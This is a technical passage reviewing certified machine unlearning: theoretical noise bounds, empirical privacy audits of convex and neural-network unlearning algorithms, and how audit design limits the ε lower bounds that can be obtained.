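An owner who knew the retrained weights would not need to unlearn. The owner therefore has to set σ from an upper limit on the distance between β_N and β̂_R. In *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, Pandey and colleagues prove such a limit for models with about as many weights as training records. Suppose R is at least as large as the distance for every forget set of up to m records. Noise with σ = R/μ then guarantees a trade-off curve on or above G_μ for all of those forget sets at once. Their theorem sets

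R = C₁ √(C₂m³ / (2λνn)),

where n is the number of records, ν is the minimum curvature of the penalty, and C₁ and C₂ grow no faster than a power of log n. The bound on the distance comes from earlier work by Zou, Auddy and colleagues, *Certified Data Removal Under High-Dimensional Settings* (2025).

The theorem makes assumptions about both the loss and the data:

- The loss on each record is convex, and the penalty is a sum of separate terms for the individual weights.
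- Both functions have three derivatives, which do not grow too quickly. This excludes the lasso penalty, which has a corner at zero.
- The records are independent draws from a model in which the label depends on the features only through a weighted sum.
- The features average zero, are suitably scaled and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and extreme labels are very rare.

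Because the data are random, the guarantee can fail for some datasets. With 100,000 records, 100,000 weights and bounded labels, the probability of failure is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The constants are a bigger obstacle. Pandey and colleagues describe them as necessarily large and list them for logistic regression with a ridge penalty. With n = 5,000, the same number of weights, λ = 0.5 and one deleted record, their formula gives an R of more than 500. For μ = 0.75, σ would then be over 600. The individual weights in their simulations are around 1, so noise on that scale would destroy the model.

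An appendix therefore suggests two practical ways to set σ. The first estimates the distance for the specific deletion request, using β_N in place of the unknown β̂_R when averaging the Hessian, so it needs no retraining. The appendix outlines why the error should vanish for large datasets but leaves a complete proof to future research. For an empty forget set, however, this method gives σ = 0, so the reference would have no noise and the formula for μ would not apply. The owner would have to use the same σ on both sides of the comparison.

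In the second method, the owner draws 100 random forget sets, retrains exactly for each one and takes the largest distance between the Newton result and the retrained model. The owner then multiplies this distance by √(log N / log 100), where N is the number of possible forget sets of that size. With 1,000 records and five deletions, N is about 8 × 10¹² and the factor is about 2.5. The paper gives no proof for this method either. The factor matches how the maximum of many independent normal variables grows, but distances between models need not behave that way. Real deletion requests may also come from unusual people or people similar to each other, whose records could move the model much further than any of the 100 random sets.

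### Simulations of accuracy

The experiments in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* measure how much the loss changes when the unlearned model replaces the retrained one, both on new data and on the deleted records. They do not estimate trade-off curves. In simulated logistic regressions with n records and n weights, for n from 500 to 5,000 and μ = 0.75, the average change in loss on new data fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. With one Newton step and Laplace noise, which Zou and colleagues used to obtain a guarantee with δ = 0, the change did not shrink as n grew. Zou and colleagues had concluded that at least two steps were necessary, even for a single deletion.

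The accuracy theorem covers only forget sets whose size m grows more slowly than the fourth root of n, which is 10 for 10,000 records. In the simulations, the difference in loss grew roughly as m^1.4, compared with about m² in the theorem, so larger deletions may be feasible.

Pandey and colleagues also found similar errors on the deleted records and on new data, and took this to confirm that the algorithm had removed the forget set's influence. This is weak evidence, because models with similar average losses can still be easy to tell apart. They cite the planted-noise experiments of Pawelczyk and colleagues to support the Gaussian curve, but those experiments used neural networks and other unlearning algorithms. In the convex case, the curve follows from the added noise, so it does not need that support. Pandey and colleagues could, however, have reported the actual distances divided by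 σ to show how much stronger the protection was than the theorem guarantees.

### Audits of two convex algorithms

Sarmasarkar and colleagues compared promised and measured protection in July 2026. Their audits of certified algorithms on neural networks had given lower bounds close to zero, and they wanted to know whether this was because the algorithms worked well or because the audit was weak. They chose convex problems because the theory is easier to check there.

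The first algorithm was the noisy Newton step of Sekhari and colleagues, which they call perturbed Newton. They applied it to a model with a single weight w. For a record with value z, the loss was

(h/2)w² + (k/6)w³ − zw,

with w confined to a range where this function is convex. The curvature, h + kw, changes with w, so the Newton step makes an error. All retained records had z = 0, which puts the retrained weight at exactly 0. All deleted records had the same large negative value, to pull the original weight w₀ as far from 0 as possible. The Newton step then lands at

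kw₀² / (2(h + kw₀)).

The audit used k = 0.005. If h were 0.1 and w₀ were −1, for example, the step would land at 0.026 instead of 0.

The second algorithm, output perturbation, shrinks the trained weights if they lie outside a ball of fixed radius, then adds enough Gaussian noise to hide the forget set's influence rather than remove it. The researchers tested it on a linear regression in which 400 deleted records followed the opposite trend to 600 others.

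For each setting, they trained 50 models with a forget set and 50 with an empty one, and fitted a normal distribution to each group's weights. They then drew 200,000 test samples from the two distributions and guessed the source of each. For the pairwise bound, they computed Clopper–Pearson limits on the two error rates and put them into the direct formula for ε. The joint bound uses the share of correct guesses and assumes δ = 0.

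The results for perturbed Newton were as follows.

| Certified ε | Noise σ | Pairwise bound on ε | Joint bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6197 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0370 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.0081 | 1.47 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.0054 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 200 | 0.0036 | 3.74 | 2.15 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 6.24 | 4.37 |
| 600 | 0.0020 | 8.52 | 6.74 |
| 800 | 0.0017 | 10.20 | 9.42 |

For output perturbation, the bounds came closer to the certified values.

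| Certified ε | Noise σ | Pairwise bound on ε | Joint bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9084 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6294 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.3756 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.2233 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.1139 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.0700 | 2.50 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 0.0441 | 4.43 | 2.70 |
| 50 | 0.0249 | 9.53 | 8.09 |
| 100 | 0.0166 | 10.20 | 11.10 |

No bound exceeds its certified value, so the audits give no reason to doubt either guarantee. But the joint bound is hard to compare with the certified ε, because Gaussian noise has no finite ε at δ = 0. So even a joint bound above the certified value would not have refuted a guarantee with a positive δ.

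The confidence level of the pairwise bound also doesn't account for error in the fitted distributions, because the Clopper–Pearson limits were computed from 200,000 samples drawn from those distributions, not from new runs of the algorithms. With 50 models on each side, the standard error of μ is about 0.2, which is small relative to μ in the lower rows of the tables but comparable to it in the upper rows. If the auditor had instead counted errors on 50 new models per side, even a perfect test would have supported an ε of only about 2.6.

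### Why the bounds fall short

According to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, the sample size limits the pairwise bound to about 10.19. With 100,000 samples per side and no errors, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on each error rate is 0.0037%, so the direct formula gives 10.2 at δ = 0.01. Both algorithms reached this maximum in the last row of their tables. An auditor would need about 10⁴⁴ samples per side to confirm an ε of 100 directly.

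Most rows are well below the ceiling, so the sample size alone cannot explain their gaps. The table below converts one row of each audit to μ to show where the rest of the gap comes from. The conversion uses δ = 0.01, which fits the ceiling, and equal rates for the two kinds of error.

| Quantity | Output perturbation | Perturbed Newton |
|---|---|---|
| Certified ε | 20 | 100 |
| μ equivalent to the certified ε | 4.5 | 12 |
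| μ implied by the audit's error rates | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| ε equivalent to that μ | 20 | 9 |
| Pairwise bound on ε | 4.4 | 2.3 |

For output perturbation, the proof is very nearly tight. Almost all of the gap between 20 and 4.4 arises because the auditor guessed the more likely source of each sample, which puts the threshold halfway between the two means, where the direct formula gives a low ε. Since the noise here is Gaussian, an auditor could have estimated μ and converted it to ε, as Nasr and colleagues did, and recovered almost the full certified value.

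For perturbed Newton, the proof itself is loose. Sekhari and colleagues limit the distance between the Newton result and the retrained weights to

2KS²m² / (c³n²),

where K limits how fast the curvature changes, S is the steepest slope of any record's loss, and c is the smallest curvature. Sarmasarkar and colleagues searched for settings in which the true distance came as close as possible to this limit, and the best they found reached 22% of it. That agrees with the table, where 2.7 is about 22% of 12.

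The choice of loss made a much better result impossible. If the deleted records all have the value −z₀ and make up a small share s of the data, w₀ is about −sz₀/h, so the true distance is about ks²z₀²/(2h³). The limit is 2ks²S²/c³. Since S is at least z₀ and c is at most h, the true distance can't be much more than a quarter of the limit. The owner has to add enough noise to cover the full limit, which makes the actual protection stronger than the certified value but reduces accuracy.

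In the extreme case of logistic regression, Sarmasarkar and colleagues obtained a lower bound of 0 and found that the true distance was at most 0.003% of the proved limit. With a certified μ of 12, the true μ would be at most about 0.0004. An auditor would need tens of millions of models on each side to distinguish a μ that small from zero, but could calculate it from the noiseless weights after a single retraining.

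## Replacing the unlearning algorithm

The convex audits followed earlier audits of neural networks, for which no formula gives the trade-off curve. Sarmasarkar and colleagues trained a small image network in the ordinary way and then deleted data from it with several unlearning algorithms. They report a "sharp separation", with lower bounds on ε close to zero for certified algorithms and often above 50 for heuristic ones. These bounds are not measurements of μ. Some of the contrast is real, but some comes from how they set up the test.

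### Guessing which half was deleted

The images came from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A random 4,500 of 45,000 training images formed a pool of candidates for deletion, and the other 40,500 formed the retain set. The auditor divides the pool into m equal batches. Each run trains a model on the retain set plus a random half of the batches, then unlearns that half. The auditor uses the unlearned model's confidence on the pool to guess which batches were in the training data. The auditor knows the initial weights and the order of the training data, but not the chosen half or any noise the algorithms add. If unlearning were perfect, the guesses would be right half the time.

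As in the previous section, comparing models that unlearned different forget sets costs a factor of two. For two possible halves, A and B, and δ = 0, any set E of models satisfies

Pr(model that unlearned A is in E) ≤ e^ε · Pr(reference is in E) ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr(model that unlearned B is in E).

With m = 6 there are 20 ways to choose three batches out of six. Suppose the auditor names one complete half. If that half is the true one, the auditor names it with some probability p. If any of the other 19 is the true one, the auditor must still name it with probability at least p · e^(−2ε), because the models are that similar. All 20 halves are equally likely beforehand, so the odds that a guess is right are at most e^(2ε) to 19. For a success rate q, this gives

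ε ≥ ½ log(19 · q / (1 − q)).

Random guessing succeeds 5% of the time and gives a bound of zero. A true success rate of 95% gives ½ log(19 · 19) = log 19, or about 2.9.

### Why the number of batches limits the result

An auditor never knows the true success rate, q. The probability that L runs are all perfect is q^L, so after L perfect runs the auditor can say with 95% confidence that q is at least 0.05^(1/L). That is 74% for ten runs and 97% for 100. Putting these values into the formula, with the appropriate number of halves in place of 20, gives the highest bound an audit can reach.

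| Batches m | Possible halves | Highest bound on ε, 10 runs | 100 runs | 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 20 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 100 | about 10²⁹ | 33.9 | 35.1 | 35.9 |
| 4,500 | about 10¹³⁵³ | 1,558 | 1,559 | 1,560 |

Adding batches helps far more than adding runs, because a correct guess among 10²⁹ possible halves is much stronger evidence than a correct guess among 20. For ten perfect runs, Sarmasarkar and colleagues quote maxima of 4.00 with m = 6 and 67.87 with m = 100. Those figures match the formula before the division by two, so the limits on ε are 2.0 and 33.9, as in the table.

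Small batches leave weaker traces, and no auditor guesses all 4,500 correctly, so the auditor may abstain on some. With a budget of r guesses, the auditor marks the r/2 highest-scoring batches as deleted and the r/2 lowest-scoring ones as never used, and makes no guess about the rest. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) describes the same option for one-run audits of differential privacy. Abstaining lowers the maximum because many different halves are consistent with a partial guess. If the auditor guesses on 60 of 100 batches and gets them all right, about 10¹¹ halves remain possible, and the maximum falls from 33.9 to 20.4.

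Sarmasarkar and colleagues used two ways of guessing. For the heuristic algorithms, every image was its own batch, so m was 4,500, and the auditor made 3,000 guesses. From 50 calibration runs, the auditor fitted two normal distributions to each image's logit scores, as in the likelihood-ratio attack, and then scored ten new runs. For the certified algorithms, m was 6. The auditor fitted a separate distribution for each of the 20 halves, then chose the half that best explained all the scores together. With 50 calibration runs per half, this takes 1,000 runs, in addition to the 100 used for the audit itself. One run took at least 45 minutes, so a single setting needs more than 800 hours of processor time.

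### Model clipping

The certified algorithm they examined most closely was model clipping, from *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025). Koloskova and Koyejo worked on both the algorithm and the audit. The algorithm's proof makes no assumption about the shape of the loss or how the owner trained the original model, so it covers ordinary neural networks.

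The algorithm first adds Gaussian noise to the trained weights. It then repeatedly takes a gradient step on the retain set, shrinks the weight vector if its length exceeds a radius C, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight. After a set number of repetitions, the owner fine-tunes the model on the retain set without noise.

Shrinking the weights makes a proof possible because it leaves any two models at most 2C apart, however different they were before. Once noise is added, the formula from the first section implies that an observer faces a trade-off curve no lower than G_μ with μ = 2C/σ. Later steps don't use the forget set, so they cannot restore its influence. Koloskova and colleagues prove that, for a fixed ε, each of these steps multiplies δ by a factor below 1. This factor is Dong and colleagues' δ(ε) at μ = 2C/σ. With C = 0.2, σ = 0.1 and ε = 1, it is about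 0.93, so 40 steps reduce δ about twentyfold, and the initial noise has to supply the rest of the reduction.

The audit covered certificates from ε = 1 to ε = 10⁵. The fourth column below follows from the other settings.

| Certified ε | Radius C | Noise σ | μ guaranteed by one step | Noisy steps | Audit lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4 | 40 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 10 | not listed | 0 |
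| 100,000 | 0.225 | 0.001 | 450 | 4,041 | 0 |

The bound was zero after the first noisy step and still zero after all 50 epochs of unlearning. This is consistent with the certificates, as Sarmasarkar and colleagues say, but with m = 6 and 100 runs, no result could have contradicted two of the certificates. Even 100 correct guesses would have given a bound of 3.2, far below 10.

The audit could in principle have tested the certificate of ε = 1, which allows an auditor to name the exact half 28% of the time. But it scored the average number of correctly guessed batches, which is three out of six by chance, and the inequality that converts this average into ε is loose when guesses are only partly right. Suppose an algorithm leaked as much as ε = 1 allows, with all wrong halves equally likely. The average would be about 3.7, and 100 runs would give a lower bound of only about 0.06. Counting exact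 halves in the same runs would give about 0.8. A bound of zero therefore provides little information even about the strictest certificate.

A second weakness is that the auditor sees only the model's predictions, while the guarantee covers its weights. In Koloskova and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, one typical setting used a radius of 0.5, noise of 0.5 and a network of 20,000 weights. The noise vector then has a length of about 71, while what remains of the trained model has a length of at most 0.5. They found that accuracy fell to almost zero during the noisy steps and then recovered quickly, and write that unlearning "effectively finds a new initialization". A network in that state predicts almost at random, so its confidence on a deleted image contains little evidence, even where the weights might contain more.

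If model clipping is close to retraining from scratch, the low bounds are plausible, but the owner saves less computation. To reach 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, retraining took 18 epochs and model clipping took 10. To reach 50%, retraining took 30 epochs and model clipping took 24.

### Unlearning without noise

The three heuristic algorithms in the comparison add no noise. Each ran for 50 epochs on networks trained the same way as those used for model clipping.

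- Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set. It is model clipping with an unlimited radius and no noise.
- Ascent raises the loss on the forget set for two epochs, then fine-tunes on the retain set.
- The interleaved method alternates for ten epochs between ordinary steps on the retain set and steps that also raise the loss on the forget set, then fine-tunes.

| Unlearning algorithm | Batches m | Scored runs | Highest possible bound | Audit lower bound on ε |
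|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model clipping | 6 | 100 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Ascent | 4,500 | 10 | about 1,040 | 79.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 4,500 | 10 | about 1,040 | 81.5 |
| Interleaved | 4,500 | 10 | about 1,040 | about 100 |

(The highest possible bound for the heuristics is lower than in the earlier table because the auditor made 3,000 guesses and abstained on 1,500 images.)

An ε of 79.5 would let some outcomes be about 10³⁴ times as likely under one model as under the other, but the auditor was still often wrong about individual images. When m is large, the bound on 2ε is roughly the logarithm of how improbable the number of correct guesses would be by chance. Working backwards from 79.5 gives about 1,985 correct guesses out of 3,000, or 66%. Each guess is weak evidence, but all 3,000 together are overwhelming evidence that the model still depends on which half it unlearned. As with planted noise, ε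 applies to the deletion of the whole half, 2,250 images, and not to the exposure of any one person.

The same calculation shows the effect of abstention. The bounds below are for ascent and come from an appendix, which gives 79.8 where the main results give 79.5. The last column is worked backwards from the second.

| Guesses made | Audit lower bound on ε | Approximate share correct |
|---|---|---|
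| 100 | 17.5 | 89% |
| 400 | 47.8 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 80.7 | 78% |
| 2,000 | 90.1 | 71% |
| 3,000 | 79.8 | 66% |
| 4,000 | 66.6 | 63% |

The most confident guesses are right nearly nine times in ten, which fits the large differences between images that Hayes and colleagues found. As the auditor makes more guesses, the bound rises at first because they add evidence, then falls because the remaining images left almost no trace. The auditor has to fix the number of guesses before seeing these results, for the same reason as with thresholds.

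If the guesses err independently, each bound has a standard error of about 3, so ascent and fine-tuning are indistinguishable. Two epochs of raising the loss on the forget set apparently achieved no more than 50 epochs of ordinary training did. The interleaved method did worse than either, with bounds of 95.6 to 100.6 depending on how often it raised the loss. Overshooting may be the reason, since the auditor detects unusually low confidence as readily as unusually high confidence. But all three algorithms left about the same accuracy on the deleted images, 59%, compared with 53% or 54% on test images, so the averages don't show whether the interleaved method overshot.

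The choice of score made a moderate difference. When the auditor fitted the normal distributions to the loss instead of the logit, the bound for ascent fell from 79.8 to 69.7.

### How sharp is the separation?

The bounds of 0 for one group and 80 to 100 for the other can't be compared fairly, because the auditor tested one group with 6 batches and the other with 4,500. Sarmasarkar and colleagues explain that certified algorithms need large batches because noise makes the trace of a small batch too faint to detect, while heuristic algorithms leave enough of a trace in single images. Choosing the batches this way is sensible for getting the strongest result for each algorithm, but not for comparing them.

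They also audited ascent with larger batches, and the bound fell sharply. The last column gives the maximum for ten perfect runs with the same number of guesses.

| Images per batch | Batches m | Highest bound found for ascent | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 | 90.1 | 693 |
| 10 | 450 | 65.2 | 121 |
| 100 | 45 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 500 | 9 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

Every row used the same unlearning algorithm. With 45 batches, the bound equals the maximum the test allows, which implies that the auditor identified all 40 guessed batches correctly in all ten runs. With nine batches, ascent gets a bound of 1.3, and an auditor who had tested every algorithm with nine batches would have reported a gap between 0 and about 1.

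One comparison holds the test fixed. Sarmasarkar and colleagues ran a variant of model clipping with a radius of 5 and noise of only 0.0001, and stopped the noisy phase after ten epochs. One step of this variant guarantees only a μ of 100,000, so it has no useful certificate. With 45 batches, 40 guesses and the image-by-image predictor, the variant's bound was 0.007 right after the first noisy step. The same test gave a bound of 13.3 for ascent. With six batches, the variant's bound was 0.112.

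The algorithms do differ, at least for an observer who sees predictions. But the variant that passed has no proof either, so a certificate does not seem to be needed for a low bound. The comparison separates algorithms that shrink the weights and add noise from those that do neither. The variant's weight vector had just lost most of its length, however, so its predictions may have been poor at that moment. Sarmasarkar and colleagues attribute the low bounds to the noise, which makes the predictions with and without a given batch overlap.

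The auditor's knowledge also favours algorithms that add noise. With the initial weights and data order fixed, fine-tuning, ascent and the interleaved method are almost deterministic, apart from rounding differences between runs and any shuffling the auditor can't see. Each half then leads to one particular model. Unless two halves lead to exactly the same model, as they would with retraining, the true ε is infinite. In that case, 79.5 and 100 measure how much of the difference this auditor found, so ranking the heuristics by them is risky. The auditor's guesses were imperfect because an image's score also depends on which other images were in the half, which the image-by-image predictor ignores.

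A low bound has the opposite problem. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* distinguishes valid audits, whose bounds rarely exceed the true ε, from those that are also asymptotically tight, whose bounds approach the true ε with enough runs. Classic audits, which use many training runs, can be both. One-run audits, on which this test is based, are valid, but experiments suggest that for some algorithms they never become tight. Sarmasarkar and colleagues pool several runs, but the small-m calculation above shows that their test has a similar gap between its bound and the true value.

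### The assumption that δ is zero

The test also assumes δ = 0, as the joint bound in the convex audits does, and Gaussian noise has no finite ε at δ = 0. Model clipping adds Gaussian noise, and its certificates have a positive δ (Koloskova and colleagues used 10⁻⁵), so even a bound above the certified ε would not have disproved those certificates.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues also derive a version for positive δ, but it becomes vacuous with thousands of batches. An (ε, δ) guarantee allows a slack of δ for any set of outcomes. Their proof adds this slack once for every possible combination of guesses, so the total slack is δ times the number of combinations. With 4,500 batches and 2,000 guesses, there are about e⁴⁴⁷⁵, or 10¹⁹⁴³, combinations. Even δ = 10⁻¹⁰ then gives an upper limit on the auditor's success rate that is far above 1, so no success rate can violate it.

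With six batches and no abstentions, there are only 20 possible guesses. For a certificate of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the slack between two halves is (1 + e) · 10⁻⁵, which raises the permitted success rate of 28% by less than 0.01 percentage points, so a valid test of that certificate was available. For ε = 10, the slack between halves rises to 0.22.

Other one-run tests allow a positive δ but are very sensitive to it. In an idealised example from *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, the auditor guesses about 1,510 of 100,000 examples and gets 1,439 right. The lower bound is ε = 2.675 at δ = 10⁻⁵, while the upper bound is 4.38. The upper bound falls to 2.675 only if δ is 393 times as large.

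For the heuristic algorithms, a more direct comparison avoids the problem. The reference model never uses any image in the pool, so an auditor who looks at it guesses correctly only by chance. Out of 3,000 guesses, the number correct has a mean of 1,500 and a standard deviation of about 27. Under an (ε, δ) guarantee, the probability that the unlearned model yields at least 1,900 correct guesses is at most e^ε times the probability of getting that many by chance, plus δ. This bound adds δ only once and involves no halving. The chance probability is below 10⁻⁴⁰, while an algorithm that averages 1,985 should exceed 1,900 in nearly every run. Even with δ = 0.1, ε would have to be above 90. The failures of the heuristics therefore don't depend on assuming δ = 0.

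### Why these bounds do not give μ

For any μ above zero, ε at δ = 0 is infinite, so the lower bound of 79.5 on ε rules out only μ = 0, and a lower bound of zero rules out no value of μ. One could choose a δ afterwards, such as 10⁻⁵, and convert the reported ε to a μ, but the audit measured nothing at that δ.

The counts of correct guesses are more useful than the ε derived from them. If ascent averaged 1,985 correct guesses, its average was 17.7 standard deviations above chance. A Gaussian guarantee limits how far unlearning can move this standardised count, just as it limited the average planted-noise score. An average this high over ten runs would imply a μ of at least about 17 for deleting the whole half, whatever the shape of the true curve. Sarmasarkar and colleagues do not report the counts, so these figures rest on reversing their formula.

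Auditors of differential privacy have already started to take this approach. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) audits through μ, as Nasr and colleagues did, and *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) works with trade-off functions and reports tight results for a Gaussian mechanism that uses random subsets of the data. *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting* (2025) estimates the curve directly instead of reconstructing it from (ε, δ) pairs. In model clipping, the last noisy step already guarantees a Gaussian curve, so an auditor with access to the weights could compare a measured μ with 2C/σ.

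## Replacing the learning algorithm

An unlearning certificate covers both the algorithm that trained the model and the one that removes the forget set. The owner sets the amount of noise using a bound on the distance between the unlearned weights and the retrained weights, and that bound depends on how training ended. If the owner later changes the training, such as by stopping earlier, the unlearning code still runs without an error and adds the same noise, but the distance may now be too large for that noise to hide.

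### Stopping training early

A single Newton step shows how this happens. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the step misses the retrained weights by at most

(M/2) · ‖H⁻¹‖ · (starting distance)².

M is an upper bound on how fast the curvature of the loss changes. For a convex loss, ‖H⁻¹‖ is one divided by the smallest curvature. The starting distance is measured from the trained weights to the retrained ones.

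Suppose M and the smallest curvature are both 1, so the factor in front of the square is 0.5. A model trained to its exact minimum starts 0.2 away from the retrained weights, and the owner adds noise with σ = 0.04. The table shows how the limit changes if training stops early and the starting distance grows.

| Starting distance | Largest possible miss | Largest possible μ | Detection at 5% FPR |
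|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 1.1 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 2 | 64% |

Doubling the distance quadruples μ because the limit grows with the square of the distance. These are worst cases, and the misses in the convex audits were well below a similar limit. Still, the owner can no longer promise μ = 0.5 without raising σ to 0.16.

The calculation assumes that the update uses the gradient on the retain set. To save time, Zhang and colleagues use the gradient on the forget set instead. At an exact minimum, the two gradients cancel apart from a known factor, so either works. After early stopping they no longer cancel, and the shortcut corrects for the deletion but not for the unfinished training. If early stopping accounts for 0.2 of the distance of 0.4, the updated model ends up about 0.2 from an exactly retrained model, which makes μ about 5. Much of this error would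 disappear if the retrained model had stopped equally early, so a certificate has to include how long the reference model trains.

Zhang and colleagues extend their guarantee to early stopping by adding an allowance for the gradient that remains when training ends. But their proof still uses the shortcut, so the allowance appears to be only about half as large as it should be. They avoid the shortcut for a series of deletions because, as they point out, the model is then no longer at a minimum.

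### Hessian-based unlearning on a neural network

Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited Zhang and colleagues' algorithm on a CIFAR-100 network, using the same 4,500 candidate images and 3,000 guesses as for the heuristic algorithms. When the forget set was a random sample, the lower bound on ε was 142.5, higher than for any of the heuristics. It was 10 when the forget set came from classes mostly absent from the retain set. The auditors attribute the failure to the network's non-convex loss, since the certificate requires a convex one.

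Zhang and colleagues' paper contradicts this account, because they wrote it to remove the convexity requirement. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) also describes their update as a method for nonconvex models, and the survey *SoK* (2026) lists approximate Newton updates among the certified methods for deep networks. On a nonconvex loss, the curvature can be close to zero or negative in some directions, which can make an ordinary Newton step enormous. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by adding a constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. They also keep the weights within a radius C throughout training, which limits the starting distance to 2C.

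The audited network did not meet these conditions, as far as the published settings show.

| Setting | Zhang and colleagues' two convolutional networks | Audited network |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the weights during training | radius 20 | none listed |
| Damping λ | 200 and 2,000 | 0.0005 |
| Noise σ | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The certificate requires λ to exceed the largest curvature. Zhang and colleagues did not verify this for the convolutional networks either, and treated λ as a setting to tune. For a smaller network, they measured the largest curvature as about 12 but used λ = 1. They argue that a smaller λ only makes the error limit larger. This argument holds only if λ is larger than the magnitude of any negative curvature, and they assumed the smallest curvature to be zero.

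So the audited combination had no certificate, but the reason was the training rule and the damping, not the lack of convexity. Even if the auditors had met every condition, a bound of 142.5 would not have refuted the certificate, because it promises so little. Zhang and colleagues' limit on the miss, before they allow for approximating the Hessian, is

2C(MC + λ) / (λ + λ_min),

where λ_min is the smallest curvature. If λ_min is zero or negative, this is always more than 2C. But the starting distance is at most 2C anyway, so an owner could skip the Newton step, just add noise, and have a tighter limit. With C = 20 and σ = 0.001, the certified μ is above 40,000. By comparison, the audit's result, converted from correct guesses as in the previous section, implies a μ of at least about 23 for deleting the whole half of the pool.

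Zhang and colleagues report certificates with ε between 100 and 5,000 and δ between 0.1 and 1, though a δ of 1 provides no guarantee. They also calculate ε with a simplified formula that is valid only when ε is below 1. The exact conversion gives an ε of about 800 million for a μ of 40,000.

One of their experiments changes only the training rule. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with and without the limit on the weights, and measured how far the unlearned weights were from the retrained ones. The distance was about 26 with the limit and 47 without it. Raising λ from 0 to 10,000 changed the distance by less than 0.4 in either case, even though the update is almost zero at 10,000. The Newton step therefore seems to have barely brought the model closer to the retrained one. Much of the distance may come from random differences between training runs, which no deletion step would remove. *On Newton's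 Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024) warns that Newton's method may not converge when the trained weights are far from the target.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues also repeated their audit with more noise. The third column works backwards from the bound to the share of correct guesses.

| Noise σ | Lower bound on ε | Approximate share correct | Accuracy on retained images | Accuracy on test images |
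|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 142.5 | 71% | 69% | 51% |
| 0.005 | 28.5 | 60% | 53% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 51% | 22% | 19% |

Adding enough noise to defeat this auditor also ruined the network. The comparison with the heuristics is also confounded, because the networks for Hessian-based unlearning were trained with a different learning-rate schedule. The gap between 142.5 and bounds of 80 to 100 therefore reflects changes in both the learning and unlearning algorithms.

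### Rewind-to-delete and full-batch training

Rewind-to-delete, by Siqiao Mu and Diego Klabjan, requires the owner to save a copy of the model before training ends. To delete data, the owner returns to that copy, trains it on the retain set for the remaining epochs and adds Gaussian noise. The early part of training used the forget set, so the noise has to hide its remaining influence.

According to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, the proof covers only full-batch training, in which every update uses the gradient over the whole training set. They trained the audited network this way for 40 epochs, with a rewind of five. At one update per epoch, it received 40 updates, compared with about 127,000 for their other CIFAR-100 networks, which trained for 400 epochs in batches of 128. Training the audited network for longer was impractical because the required noise grows exponentially with the number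 of epochs.

The resulting network was about 4% accurate, compared with 1% for guessing and about 55% for the other networks. The lower bounds on ε were small at all three learning rates tested (0.1, 0.01 and 0.001). Sarmasarkar and colleagues count this as a certified method passing the audit. The small bounds are consistent with the certificate, but a network that has barely learned its training data has little to unlearn. An owner who wants a useful model would train in small batches, which the proof doesn't cover, and the audit did not test that combination.

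### Models trained with differential privacy

Differentially private training limits how much any one record can influence a model, so it should make deletion easier. Gu, He and Chen tested this in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025). For each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained 500 ResNet-18 networks on random halves of the data, so each image was used to train about 250 of them. They trained some networks in the ordinary way and others with DP-SGD, the private training method that Nasr and colleagues audited. The privacy parameter ε was 2 or 6, though one caption gives 4 instead of 6.

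They then used three heuristic algorithms to delete either the most or the least exposed images. One was Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD). Another, SalUn, mainly changes the weights that matter most for the forget set. The third alters the weights so that probing them gives the same results as probing a network that never saw the data.

The test for each image used the ratio of an attack's detection rate to its false positive rate. This ratio had to fall for deleted images and stay within the limit set by ε for retained ones. In the ordinary networks, most deleted images became safer, but a small share became more exposed. In the private networks, every deleted image became safer than in the original model, though not necessarily as safe as retraining would make it.

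The retained images did worse. In the private networks, all three algorithms pushed some of them over the limit, more often after deleting the most exposed images and less often with the larger ε.

There are two plausible causes. A privacy guarantee still holds after any later processing that doesn't use the training data, but SSD, for example, uses that data again to decide which weights to shrink. Deletion itself can also expose other records, even with retraining, because an image that was unremarkable among similar images stands out once they are gone.

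The size of the harm is uncertain, partly because Gu and colleagues describe the limit on the ratio of detection rate to FPR in two ways. Their introduction uses the limit implied by differential privacy with ε = 2, which is e² ≈ 7.4, ignoring δ. Their formal criterion compares the ratio with ε itself, which makes the limit 2. An image with a ratio of 5 would therefore pass under the first limit but fail under the second.

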